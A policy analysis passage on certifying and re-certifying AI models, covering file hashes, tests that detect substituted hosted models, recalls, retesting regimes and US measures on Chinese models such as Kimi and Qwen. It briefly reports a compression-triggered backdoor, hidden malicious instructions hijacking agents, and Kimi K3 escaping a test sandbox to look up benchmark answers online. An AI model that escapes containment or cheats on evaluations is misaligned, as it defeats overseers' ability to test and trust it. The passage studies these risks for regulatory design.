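A signed certificate still has to identify the model it covers. A name such as "Qwen" isn't enough, since anyone can give a file that name, but the certificate could include the file's hash. SHA-256, the most widely used hashing method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash.

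There are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible hashes. A dishonest developer might try to prepare two files with the same hash, a harmless one for the laboratory to test and a harmful one to give customers. Because any matching pair would do, finding one would take about 2^128 attempts, or 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take roughly 11 trillion years.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights (often split into parts), a table for dividing text into tokens, and a template that arranges each conversation before the model processes it. Someone could add a harmful instruction to the template without changing the weights. The laboratory should therefore list the hash of every file that affects the model's behaviour and put a hash of that list on the certificate. The buyer's software would repeat the calculation and block any model that didn't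 match. At a gigabyte a second, checking a 64-gigabyte model would take about a minute, so a company could check every copy it installs instead of one in 2,100.

A match proves that the buyer has the file the laboratory tested, but a file with a trigger that the laboratory missed will also match.

### A compressed copy that no longer matches

Quantization illustrates a drawback of exact matching. Suppose a laboratory certifies the Qwen model from the Harrow Software example, and a company then reduces each weight from 16 bits to 4 so the model will run on a cheaper graphics processor.

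Four bits can represent only 16 values. If a block of weights ranges from −0.15 to 0.15, the compression program can space the 16 values 0.02 apart, at −0.15, −0.13 and so on. A weight of 0.0371 becomes 0.03, and no weight in the block moves by more than 0.01. Suppose the compressed model gives the same answer as the original to 970 of 1,000 test questions. For most purposes the company has the same model, but its hash does not match the one on the certificate. A hash check would reject this copy just as it would reject one in which a criminal had planted a trigger. Even saving the same numbers in a different file format would make the check fail.

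The laboratory could avoid much of this trouble by making the most popular compressed versions itself and certifying their hashes as well. It could also certify a particular compression program with particular settings. For simple rounding, anyone who used that program and those settings would get an identical file with a matching hash. But some methods adjust the weights using sample text and may give slightly different results on different machines. Huawei had the same problem with its builds.

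A more lenient regulator might accept any copy whose weights all lie within 0.01 of the certified ones. An examiner with both files could check this quickly, but the rule would not be safe. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly after ordinary compression. A buyer could compress such a model in good faith, stay within the limit and still trigger the bad behavior. The laboratory should therefore test the compressed versions before certifying them.

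### Checking which model a hosted service runs

Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warned that providers may quietly serve a compressed or fine-tuned version to save money or change the model's behaviour. Some evidence suggests that services do differ from the models they advertise. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

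Bruckner found a cheap way to recognise a language model, which relies on models being bad at choosing at random. If you ask a model repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, it will give a few numbers more often than the rest, and those numbers differ between models. Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In a typical case, a model's most common answer made up 71 percent of its replies. The survey collected 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

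To compare two sets of answers, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2,

where P and Q are the shares of each answer from the two models and M is the average of P and Q. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how varied the answers are. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model says "heads" 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, D is 0.81 − (0.47 + 0.97) / 2, or about 0.09. The test averages D over all the tasks and languages, and rejects a service whose answers are too far from those of a trusted copy.

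A stricter limit accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. At the limit where both errors were equally common, each had a rate of 7.3 percent with the full set of questions and 10.6 percent with about 120. Even with the full set, an authority that checked 1,000 honest services would wrongly reject about 73, so the test is good enough to decide which services deserve a closer look, but not to punish anyone.

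The real error rate may be higher, because Bruckner's "genuine" comparisons used two halves of the same set of answers. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers offered supposedly the same model, their answers differed more than would be expected even of different models. Some providers may have altered the model, while others may only have used different software or settings.

A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with such differences directly. It also looks for a subtler kind of cheating, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The examiner needs a copy of the certified model's weights. For each answer from the service, the examiner's copy calculates how surprising every token is, and the test combines the results into a score,

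z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability the copy gave it), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the copy's probabilities at that point. If the certified model wrote the answer, z should usually be close to zero. If the scores follow a normal curve, z should exceed 3 in about one in 740 such answers.

An honest provider may use a different temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. This shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the examiner first finds the temperature that best centres the batch's scores on zero. Answers from a substitute model still stand out individually after this adjustment. The examiner then counts the scores above 3 and compares the total with a limit set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 sets of legitimate settings.

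*API-TAIL* applied this test to 26 honest services offering Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents in fees, the test wrongly flagged each service at most 6.9 percent of the time. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Under the same conditions, the older test by Zhu and colleagues detected none of the swaps it was tried on.

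The test never detected a 10 percent swap to the previous version of Qwen, as served on the developer's own platform, when the requests resembled those of ordinary users. At 25 percent, it caught only 7 percent of the swaps. This failure matters a good deal for certificates because a developer could quietly go back to an older version.

Some of the honest services ran the model at 8 bits per weight and others at 16. The test can therefore accept a compressed copy that a hash would reject, but it can't show that a service runs one particular file. For a foreign model whose weights are secret, an examiner would have to compare answers instead, as Bruckner did. The laboratory could record which numbers and colours the model picks most often on the day of the test, then repeat the questions every week. This wouldn't work for every service, because Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden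 reasoning can't be switched off.

### Where the checks could take place

Several organisations could compare models with certificates, whoever the law treats as the importer.

| Place | What it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Download platform | The hash of every uploaded file | Files from foreign platforms, or shared privately |
| Cloud company | Every model in its own catalogue | Models on rented machines it doesn't inspect, and on customers' own computers |
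| App store | Model files inside an app, and the service the app claims to use | Websites, most business software, and hosted models that change after approval |
| Government purchasing | Hashes of delivered models, and identity tests of hosted ones | Whatever private companies use |

A download platform could check the most files for the least money. It could show a mark beside each file that matches a valid certificate, and warn users about files on a red list. Blocking every file without a certificate would be a mistake, because most models on Hugging Face will never have one.

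A certificate check has more effect at the point of sale. A cloud company that sells models from a catalogue could refuse to list uncertified ones and run the hash check itself whenever it installs a copy. App stores are better placed to protect consumers, who are unlikely to look up a certificate before downloading a chatbot. But an app can pass review and switch to a different model the next day, so the store would need to repeat the identity tests.

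Government purchasing is the most practical place to start. An agency can require a matching certificate in its contracts without a new economy-wide law, and can withhold payment if the model doesn't match. The Senate's proposed bill of materials for defence contractors has a field that could hold the hash. Purchasing would cover only a small part of the market at first, but contractors that sell the same product to private customers would have a reason to use the certified model for everyone.

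GAO's criticism applies to all four places. If companies only have to type a hash into a form, some will copy it from the certificate without checking their own files. Inspectors should recalculate a random sample of hashes on the machines that run the models.

### Reporting hazards and recalling products

Some dangerous products will get through any check. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) therefore also requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell CPSC immediately about certain defects, risks and rule violations, unless they know the agency already has adequate information. CPSC can order a company to warn the public and to recall a hazardous product.

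The penalties for failing to report a hazard can be heavy. In 2026 a treadmill company agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report a fall hazard immediately, according to CPSC. A year earlier, two former executives of Gree USA received prison sentences of 38 and 40 months in a case over unreported hazards. The recall in that case had cited about 450 fires. EconoTimes, citing the Justice Department, reports that they were the first company executives to be criminally prosecuted under this reporting law.

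Recalls work much better for products in warehouses than for those in homes. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) records that companies corrected 65 percent of the recalled products in 865 cases that closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, but this includes products that had not yet been sold. Kids In Danger, a group that campaigns for safer children's products, counts products in consumers' hands separately in its *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024). In the 34 recalls with enough data, companies corrected an average of 46 percent of all units, but only 22 percent of those that consumers had. If half of 10,000 recalled toys were still in warehouses, and the company retrieved all of those and 22 percent of the rest, it could report a success rate of 61 percent even though 3,900 of the 5,000 toys sold were never corrected.

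Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an even lower estimate: people return or discard only 6 to 10 percent of recalled products. None of these figures is very reliable. Many people throw away cheap toys without telling the company, so CPSC thinks the official rate probably understates how well its notices work. False refund claims can also distort the rate. GAO found that only 61 percent of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their monthly progress reports.

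Williams found that recalls work best when the company contacts customers directly. To do this for an AI model, the company needs to know who uses it before anything goes wrong. A company that hosts its model has a list of paying customers, but the developer of a free model may not know who any of its users are.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment shows how slow and expensive a recall can be when a product has become part of other companies' systems. The 2020 law behind it offered to reimburse phone companies for the work. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion and did not authorise the FCC to borrow the other $3.08 billion until December 2024.

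By June 15, 2026, companies had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others had received extensions. Companies had blamed delays on late deliveries, a lack of workers and bad weather, as well as the shortage of money. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reported that the FCC repaid the loan in September with proceeds from a spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion.

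Replacing an AI model doesn't require sending workers up towers, as replacing phone network equipment does. A company that uses Qwen unaltered might switch to another model in days. But a company like Airbnb would have to repeat its fine-tuning, adjust its instructions and test everything again, and DoorDash might have to do this for many models at once. Even so, the cost would probably be far lower than for phone networks.

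Reimbursement also gave phone companies a reason to declare what they owned. A company that expects only expense and bad publicity may keep quiet about a banned model, and a model is much easier to hide than a phone mast. If a government ever ordered the removal of a widely used model, helping small companies with the cost could be a cheap way to find the copies.

### Withdrawing a model

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, whereas a toy company cannot recall its toys that quickly. To force a withdrawal, an authority needs some leverage over the provider, such as a local representative or control over payments. Sudden withdrawal can also cause harm, because every product that depends on the model stops working at once. Customers should have a second model ready, and for minor faults the authority could give them a few days to switch.

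An authority can't recall weights that have already been downloaded, but it can still limit how far a dangerous model spreads. If Hugging Face delisted the model, most new users would have to make some effort to find it, and servers that download it each time they start would fail until someone changed their settings. Delisting would do little to stop a criminal, who could get the file elsewhere, but it would help with ordinary companies that hadn't heard about the fault.

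Platforms could also send notices to every account that had downloaded the file. This would reach only some users, since people can download many models without an account, and an engineer who tried a model two years ago may have changed jobs. The software that runs models could do better by checking each file's hash against a public list of withdrawn models, much as web browsers can check for revoked security certificates. The check would miss compressed and fine-tuned copies because their hashes would be different, so whoever issues the notice should name the whole model family and ask companies to search their bills of materials for it.

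A recall depends on someone noticing the fault. Suppose a model leaks private data once in every 100,000 conversations. A company that handles 1,000 conversations a day would have about one leak every 100 days, and might miss it or blame its own staff. If 200 such companies reported every leak to the same office, the office would receive about two reports a day and could recognise the pattern within a week. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the companies that use a downloaded model are usually the first to see it fail. Their reports would need to include the model's hash so that the office could tell whether they all had the same faulty file or different problems.

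## Keeping a certificate valid when the model changes

A hash ties a certificate to one exact set of files, but developers often replace those files within months. Toy makers also change their products, and part 1107 of the federal consumer product rules sets out when an old test is no longer valid. Regulators of medical devices, cars and AI systems have had to go further and write rules for software that changes after sale.

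### When a toy needs another test

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material change* section defines the changes after which a laboratory must retest a toy as those in design, manufacturing process or source of parts that a manufacturer taking due care "knows, or should know" could affect compliance. The manufacturer or importer judges this without asking the CPSC, but because of the words "should know", it can't keep an old certificate by not looking into a change. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), it should also consider whether a new process brings the product under a rule that didn't apply before.

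When a toy maker changes the paint, only the paint needs a new test, but changing some other parts can affect the whole toy. According to CPSC's *Material Change Testing*, a firm that switches axle suppliers for a wooden toy car may have to test the whole car again, because a part that comes off could choke a child. Testing only the changed part rarely works for AI models, because training adjusts the same weights for every task. An update meant to make a model better at writing code can also change what it refuses to do.

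According to CPSC's *Periodic Testing*, toys in continuous production normally need periodic tests at least once a year. The maximum interval rises to two years for a firm with a written plan for its own quality checks, and to three for a firm that uses an accredited laboratory for its continued testing. Firms should test more often if results vary widely or come close to the limit, or if a mould is wearing out.

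An importer with little or no control over production may be unable to meet these conditions. The CPSC warns that such an importer will probably have to test each new shipment as if it were the first. American companies that download Kimi models have no control over how Moonshot trains them, so by the same reasoning every new version would need its own test.

### Planning changes to medical devices

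Some medical devices use AI, for example to look for signs of a stroke in brain scans. A manufacturer may want to retrain the software regularly on new scans, and applying to the FDA each time would be slow. The agency therefore allows a predetermined change control plan. Manufacturers can make changes that the agency authorised with the original application without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explained when the FDA finalised its guidance that December.

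FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and assess their effects. A plan for the stroke software might allow retraining on scans from new makes of scanner if each version finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of 2,000 scans. A version that found only 94 percent, or one designed to detect tumours, would fall outside the plan. Once the FDA has decided what may change, the manufacturer decides whether each new version qualifies.

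Such a plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training across "hundreds of downstream domains", with gains in all of them, and no list of intended changes could usefully cover that. But a plan could set limits for every future version, such as a maximum score on a hacking test and a maximum rate of successful hijackings. The developer would then need a new assessment only before releasing a version that exceeded those limits.

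### Software updates for cars

Carmakers can now change a car's brakes or driver assistance with over-the-air software updates. UN Regulation 156 covers these updates mainly by certifying the manufacturer's procedures. An approval authority examines how the company manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, contrasts this with conventional vehicle rules because the agency's assessors audit management systems and interview people. The EU has applied the regulation to new types of car since July 2022. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind it.

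Before each software update, including any change to settings, the manufacturer must work out and record whether the update affects anything an authority has approved, whether it adds or enables a function, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. If the approval is unaffected, the manufacturer can install the update without asking anyone. If the update affects the approved vehicle type, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or demand another test report.

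Carmakers have an incentive to decide that an update doesn't matter, so the regulation requires the authority to check their decisions periodically, particularly decisions not to notify it. The authority may check only a sample. Carmakers must also keep a register of software versions with hashes or similar codes, tell owners what an update changes, and make sure that the car can return to its previous software version or a safe state if an update fails.

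Importing countries may not trust each other's audits. At a UN session in September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of these management certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. An American regulator would probably be at least as reluctant to accept a Chinese authority's audit of Moonshot. The technical side is also still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification numbers to 13 vehicle regulations. A UN working party was still considering the plan in September 2026.

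### Europe's two tests for modified AI

The EU AI Act treats finished AI systems and general-purpose models differently. The provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Providers can therefore avoid some new assessments by describing planned changes in the original documents.

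The FDA takes a similar approach, but its staff review a device manufacturer's plan, whereas most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. A notified body that issues a certificate must examine any later change that could affect compliance. The certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products such as lifts and four years for the other high-risk uses. If another company substantially modifies a system, it takes over the provider's duties.

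Under the Act's guidelines, the test for someone else's modification of a general-purpose model is whether it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold for this, a third of the original training compute, as high. If the original compute is unknown and cannot be estimated, Freshfields reports that the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

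The invented company Harrow Software stayed far below this threshold when it fine-tuned Qwen. If each of its 50,000 job applications contained 1,000 tokens, then at six operations per weight for each token, the fine-tuning took 6 × 32 billion × 50 million, or about 9.6 × 10^18 operations. The threshold, a third of the original training, is about 9.6 × 10^23 operations, so Harrow used one hundred-thousandth of it. Fine-tuning on that scale could still change which applicants the model prefers.

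The original developer has even more freedom. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that all of its later work on a model, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The Commission wrote these rules to settle who has a provider's duties, and they work reasonably well for that, but they would be a poor guide to when a model needs another safety test.

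The regimes differ most in who first decides that a change matters:

| Regime | What may change without a new assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US children's products | Anything that could not affect compliance | The manufacturer or importer, taking due care |
| FDA change plans | Changes described in the plan | The FDA in advance, then the manufacturer for each version |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software that leaves the approved features unaffected | The manufacturer, with sample checks by the authority |
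| EU high-risk systems | Planned changes, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | The provider, or a notified body if it issued the certificate |
| EU general-purpose models | All later work by the developer, and most fine-tuning by others | The company making the change, subject to the AI Office |

### How long Kimi K3's results lasted

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026. The American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, published their preliminary assessment on July 23, four days before the planned release of the weights. It covered only cyber capability, and the institutes said they ran a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI intended to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public.

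Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on October 23, 99 days after K3. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mostly in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, K3.1 Pro still solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3 percent for K3.

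A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that Moonshot's other training had added, or about a sixth. K3.1 Pro's odds of solving a task were still about 8.5 times K3's.

If a rule had allowed models to solve at most half of these tasks, K3 would have passed comfortably and K3.1 Pro would have failed by 31 points. An importer who assumed that K3's certificate also covered K3.1 Pro would have been wrong after little more than three months, well within the one-year interval for toys. The European guidelines would still count K3.1 Pro as the same model, although its developer would have to keep assessing it if it had systemic risk.

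An old certificate can also make a new version look worse than it is. On another of Moonshot's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent for K3 to 8.3 percent for K3.1 Pro. A company that needed accurate answers and had no use for hacking ability would be worse off if only K3 had a certificate.

K3's certificate would remain useful for anyone still running K3's original files. Weights don't wear out, but attackers keep inventing jailbreaks and ways to hijack agents, so an old refusal score can overstate an unchanged model's resistance to attack. A yearly retest of an unaltered model should concentrate on attacks invented since the last test and on any hazards the first test could not measure.

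### Four kinds of change

A new version is only one way for a certificate to go out of date.

| Change | Who can tell | What the old certificate still covers |
|---|---|---|
| New version from the developer | Anyone who compares the hashes or names | The previous version only |
| Silent update to a hosted model | The provider, and sometimes an outside tester | Nothing certain, unless the provider records its updates |
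| Further training by a user | The user, and examiners with both sets of weights | The original model, but not the altered one |
| New tools or instructions | The company that deploys the model | The model itself, but not the whole product |

A new version is the easiest change to regulate, because the developer usually announces it. Variants are harder. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro alongside a Highspeed version that runs two to three times faster. If the extra speed came only from better software, the laboratory would need to do little more than confirm that the answers were the same. If it came from different weights, the variant would need its own test.

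**A silent update** changes the model a customer uses but not its name, price or web address. Even a well-meant update can introduce problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. Its pre-release tests had not specifically measured flattery. Outside tests can also miss such changes, so a certificate for a hosted model should require the provider to log every update and report it to the laboratory.

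Further training by a user can remove a model's safeguards, or weaken them even if the user only wanted better answers about insurance claims. A certificate for the base model therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned copy will still refuse harmful requests. The company that did the training should retest the copy's refusals and whatever the training was meant to improve. If the training was light, the company could more safely rely on the base model's results for slant or code security, but only after a short check that they had not changed.

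Some products are further removed from the model a laboratory tested. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model, Inkling. A buyer could learn almost nothing about Inkling from K2.5's certificate, although Inkling might well qualify as a derivative under the Senate's proposed definition.

**New tools or instructions** can make a product more dangerous even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a customer-support model follows one in 50 malicious instructions hidden in emails. If it can only draft replies for staff to approve, most of its mistakes will be harmless. If it can issue refunds of up to $500, the same failure rate can cost the company an average of $10 per hidden instruction. Internet access can also affect test scores. As Constantin reported, K3 escaped from an isolated test environment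 in August and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

The hash on the certificate would still match in all of these cases, so the deployer has to watch for such changes. It could apply the AI Act's test of whether the product has a new purpose or no longer meets a requirement. For most companies, a simpler rule would be to retest whenever the model gains the ability to spend money, run code, send messages or read private data, but not for minor changes such as rewording a greeting.

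### A retesting schedule for Moonshot's year

An importing country that wanted to certify everything Moonshot released in 2026 would have five main releases to cover: K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code, K3 and K3.1 Pro. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) dates K2.5 to January and K2.6 to April 20. Moonshot's website lists K2.7 Code, a programming model whose number places it between K2.6 and K3.

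The preliminary assessment of K3 appeared within a week of the model's release. As a rough guide, assume that one team of testers needs a week for each of the five hazards that require separate tests, so a full test takes five team-weeks. This is probably optimistic, because the two institutes ran only some of their tests for one hazard in that week. The country could then choose between three approaches:

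- **Full retest.** The laboratory repeats every test on every release.
- **Test of differences.** The laboratory spends one team-week on a short version of every test, then a full week on each hazard whose results have moved. A new base model still gets a full test. Assume that results moved for two hazards in K2.6, two in K2.7 Code and three in K3.1 Pro.
- **Process certificate.** The laboratory spends three team-weeks a year auditing how Moonshot tests its own models. It also spends one team-week per release repeating a random part of those tests.

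| Release in 2026 | Full retest (team-weeks) | Test of differences (team-weeks) | Process certificate (team-weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, January | 5 | 5 | 1, plus 3 for the audit |
| K2.6, April 20 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| K2.7 Code, between K2.6 and K3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| K3, July 16 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, October 23 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **20** | **8** |

The test of differences saves only a fifth of the work on big releases, because they change a lot at once. It would save far more on small updates, and it can detect a big change with few tasks. By the sample-size formula given earlier for insecure code, a laboratory would need only about 13 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 33.3 to 81 percent, though the formula is rough for such small samples. Detecting a rise from 33 to 38 percent would take about 1,400 tasks per version. UK AISI has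 released a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough.

Small changes can also add up. If a laboratory ignored any rise of less than five points, a developer could make ten updates of four points each and gain 40 points without triggering a full test. The laboratory should compare each version with the last one it tested fully, rather than the previous one. It should also check every version against the fixed limit, since a small rise can push a model that is already close to the limit over it.

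A process certificate needs the least laboratory time and doesn't hold up releases, but it depends most on the developer's honesty. Moonshot published the jump in its own hacking score, which is a good sign, but it didn't have to and may be less open about other hazards. A developer could also deceive the people who check it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The random retests would catch some false results, though less reliably for hosted models.

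Timing matters as well as the amount of work. A single team that began a full test of K3 on July 16 would have finished on August 20, more than three weeks after the planned release of the weights and too late to stop anyone from downloading them. Five teams working in parallel could have finished in a week with the same total number of team-weeks, but that is still more than twice the 72 hours that one proposal would allow for assessments.

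Moonshot planned an 11-day gap between offering K3 as a service and publishing its weights, and gave itself up to 12 days for K3.1 Pro. A country could ask developers to keep such a gap so that a laboratory can test the model while the provider can still withdraw it. Developers would lose little by agreeing, since they can sell hosted access in the meantime. They might reasonably object if the laboratory were often late, so the rule would also need a deadline for the laboratory.

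Silent updates would come too often for a laboratory to retest each one in full. A provider that changed its hosted model every two weeks would make 26 updates a year. Testing them all in full would take 130 team-weeks, and even the short version of the tests would take 26 team-weeks. Regulation 156 offers the most useful template for handling these updates. The provider would assess each update, record its hash, tell customers what had changed and keep the previous version ready in case of trouble. The laboratory would check a random sample, including updates that the provider had judged too minor to report.

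The country could combine these approaches by fully testing new base models, testing later versions for differences, and auditing the provider's process for updating the hosted service. In Moonshot's case, testing the five releases would take 20 team-weeks, the annual audit three, and random checks of silent updates two, for a total of 25. Five full retests would also take 25 team-weeks but would not cover updates between releases.

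## Choosing between testing, disclosure and bans

A government that finds full testing too much work has easier options. It can require companies to disclose which foreign models they use, stop its own agencies from buying those models, or ban models from the market based on their country of origin. Some of these measures also address dangers that laboratory tests cannot measure. American officials and members of Congress have proposed several of them, but as of December 2026 a private company with no defence contracts can still use almost any Chinese model without testing it or telling anyone.

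### Voluntary tests without open weights

The current federal testing programme rests on an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and directs agencies to set up a voluntary process for the most advanced models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval.

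On August 4 officials told the large AI companies that the administration would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha relayed a Bloomberg report that this included Chinese models (*硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026)). China's state news agency Xinhua reported that the tests cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that officials might review an exempt model later if its abilities increased sharply (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026)).

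Outsiders can't check these accounts against the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published it. Bot Mutiny reported that in a later freedom-of-information lawsuit, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. Developers therefore can't look up what counts as "state-of-the-art", and foreign governments can't tell whether the tests would satisfy their own rules.

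The exemption changes less for Chinese open-weight models than it seems to. Early access depends on the developer's cooperation, and Moonshot has little reason to send Washington its weights a month before release. Once the weights are public, CAISI can download them, and government testing has continued on that basis. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, NIST has identified a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. But CAISI has no duty to test any particular model, and a bad result has no legal consequence for companies that use the model.

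Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the light approach by arguing that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed. He exaggerated, but test results for AI models do go out of date quickly. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has suggested an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely police themselves under government supervision. AI companies would have a large say in its safety reviews. Such a body could write test methods faster than Congress, but Alibaba would probably not join, so the body would have to set rules for the American companies that host or deploy Alibaba's Qwen models.

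### Naming the companies that use Chinese models

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the plan as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

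Disclosure would let people ask questions about a model they might not otherwise know was there, such as the Chinese one inside Composer 2. It needs no laboratory, and it could help an authority warn the companies using a model if someone found a fault in it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, called disclosure "an important step in managing the potential risks".

Customers would learn very little from a bare statement that a company uses Chinese AI, though. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese ones, yet its Qwen assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Both statements can be true. Customers would need to know where the model runs, what data it handles and whether anyone has tested the version that answers them. A company that sends customers' messages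 to a server in China should have to give a different notice from one that runs a tested copy in Virginia.

Publishing every detail would also help attackers. If a company names the exact open-weight model behind its support desk, a criminal can download it and practise jailbreaks in private. The company could instead publish the model's family, location and purpose, and give the exact version and hash to a regulator. This would turn the bill of materials that the Senate has proposed for defence contractors into a register of models in use.

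The rule would be more useful if it covered the base model in every product, wherever the model came from. Customers would learn just as much about Composer 2, and could also find out whether a product relied on an American model with a known fault. But a broader rule would defeat part of the plan's purpose, because officials want the notice to put companies off Chinese models in particular.

### Purchasing bans

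A government has more freedom to restrict its own purchases than those of others. The Defense Department is already barred from using DeepSeek's systems, and two current bills would widen that ban.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) on October 1, 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the bill would stop the federal government from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from their systems and could not buy software built on them. The Office of Management and Budget would have 60 days after enactment to write the rules. The bill would allow limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

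Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorization bill applies only to the Defense Department, but its broad definition of derivatives covers more American products. It was still a proposal in mid-October, according to Zhou. Congress passes a defence authorization bill every year, usually in December, so this section probably has a better chance of becoming law than the China FIREWALL Act, although negotiators could still change or drop it. MeriTalk reported that an earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have required agencies to get approval from Congress and the Office of Management and Budget before using AI from companies such as DeepSeek.

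Purchasing bans are quick to apply because an official needs only a list of developers, and their effects can extend well beyond government purchases. A software company that wants federal contracts may find it simpler to drop Chinese models for every customer than to maintain two versions. Under the China FIREWALL Act, Harrow Software, the invented company that built a hiring tool on Qwen, could not sell the tool to a federal agency even if the tool did better than every American rival in tests.

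A list also applies regardless of how a model is used. In September Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The regulations are public, so a leak would do no harm, and users can check search results against the text. The bill would ban this use along with much riskier ones, such as using the same model in a program that reads tax records.

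### The House chairmen's recommendations

The House report of November 20, 2026 combines most of these ideas. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, made 12 nonbinding recommendations under five headings. The first two headings are "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running". The other three cover shared threat information, the extraction of abilities from American models, and lasting rules agreed with allies.

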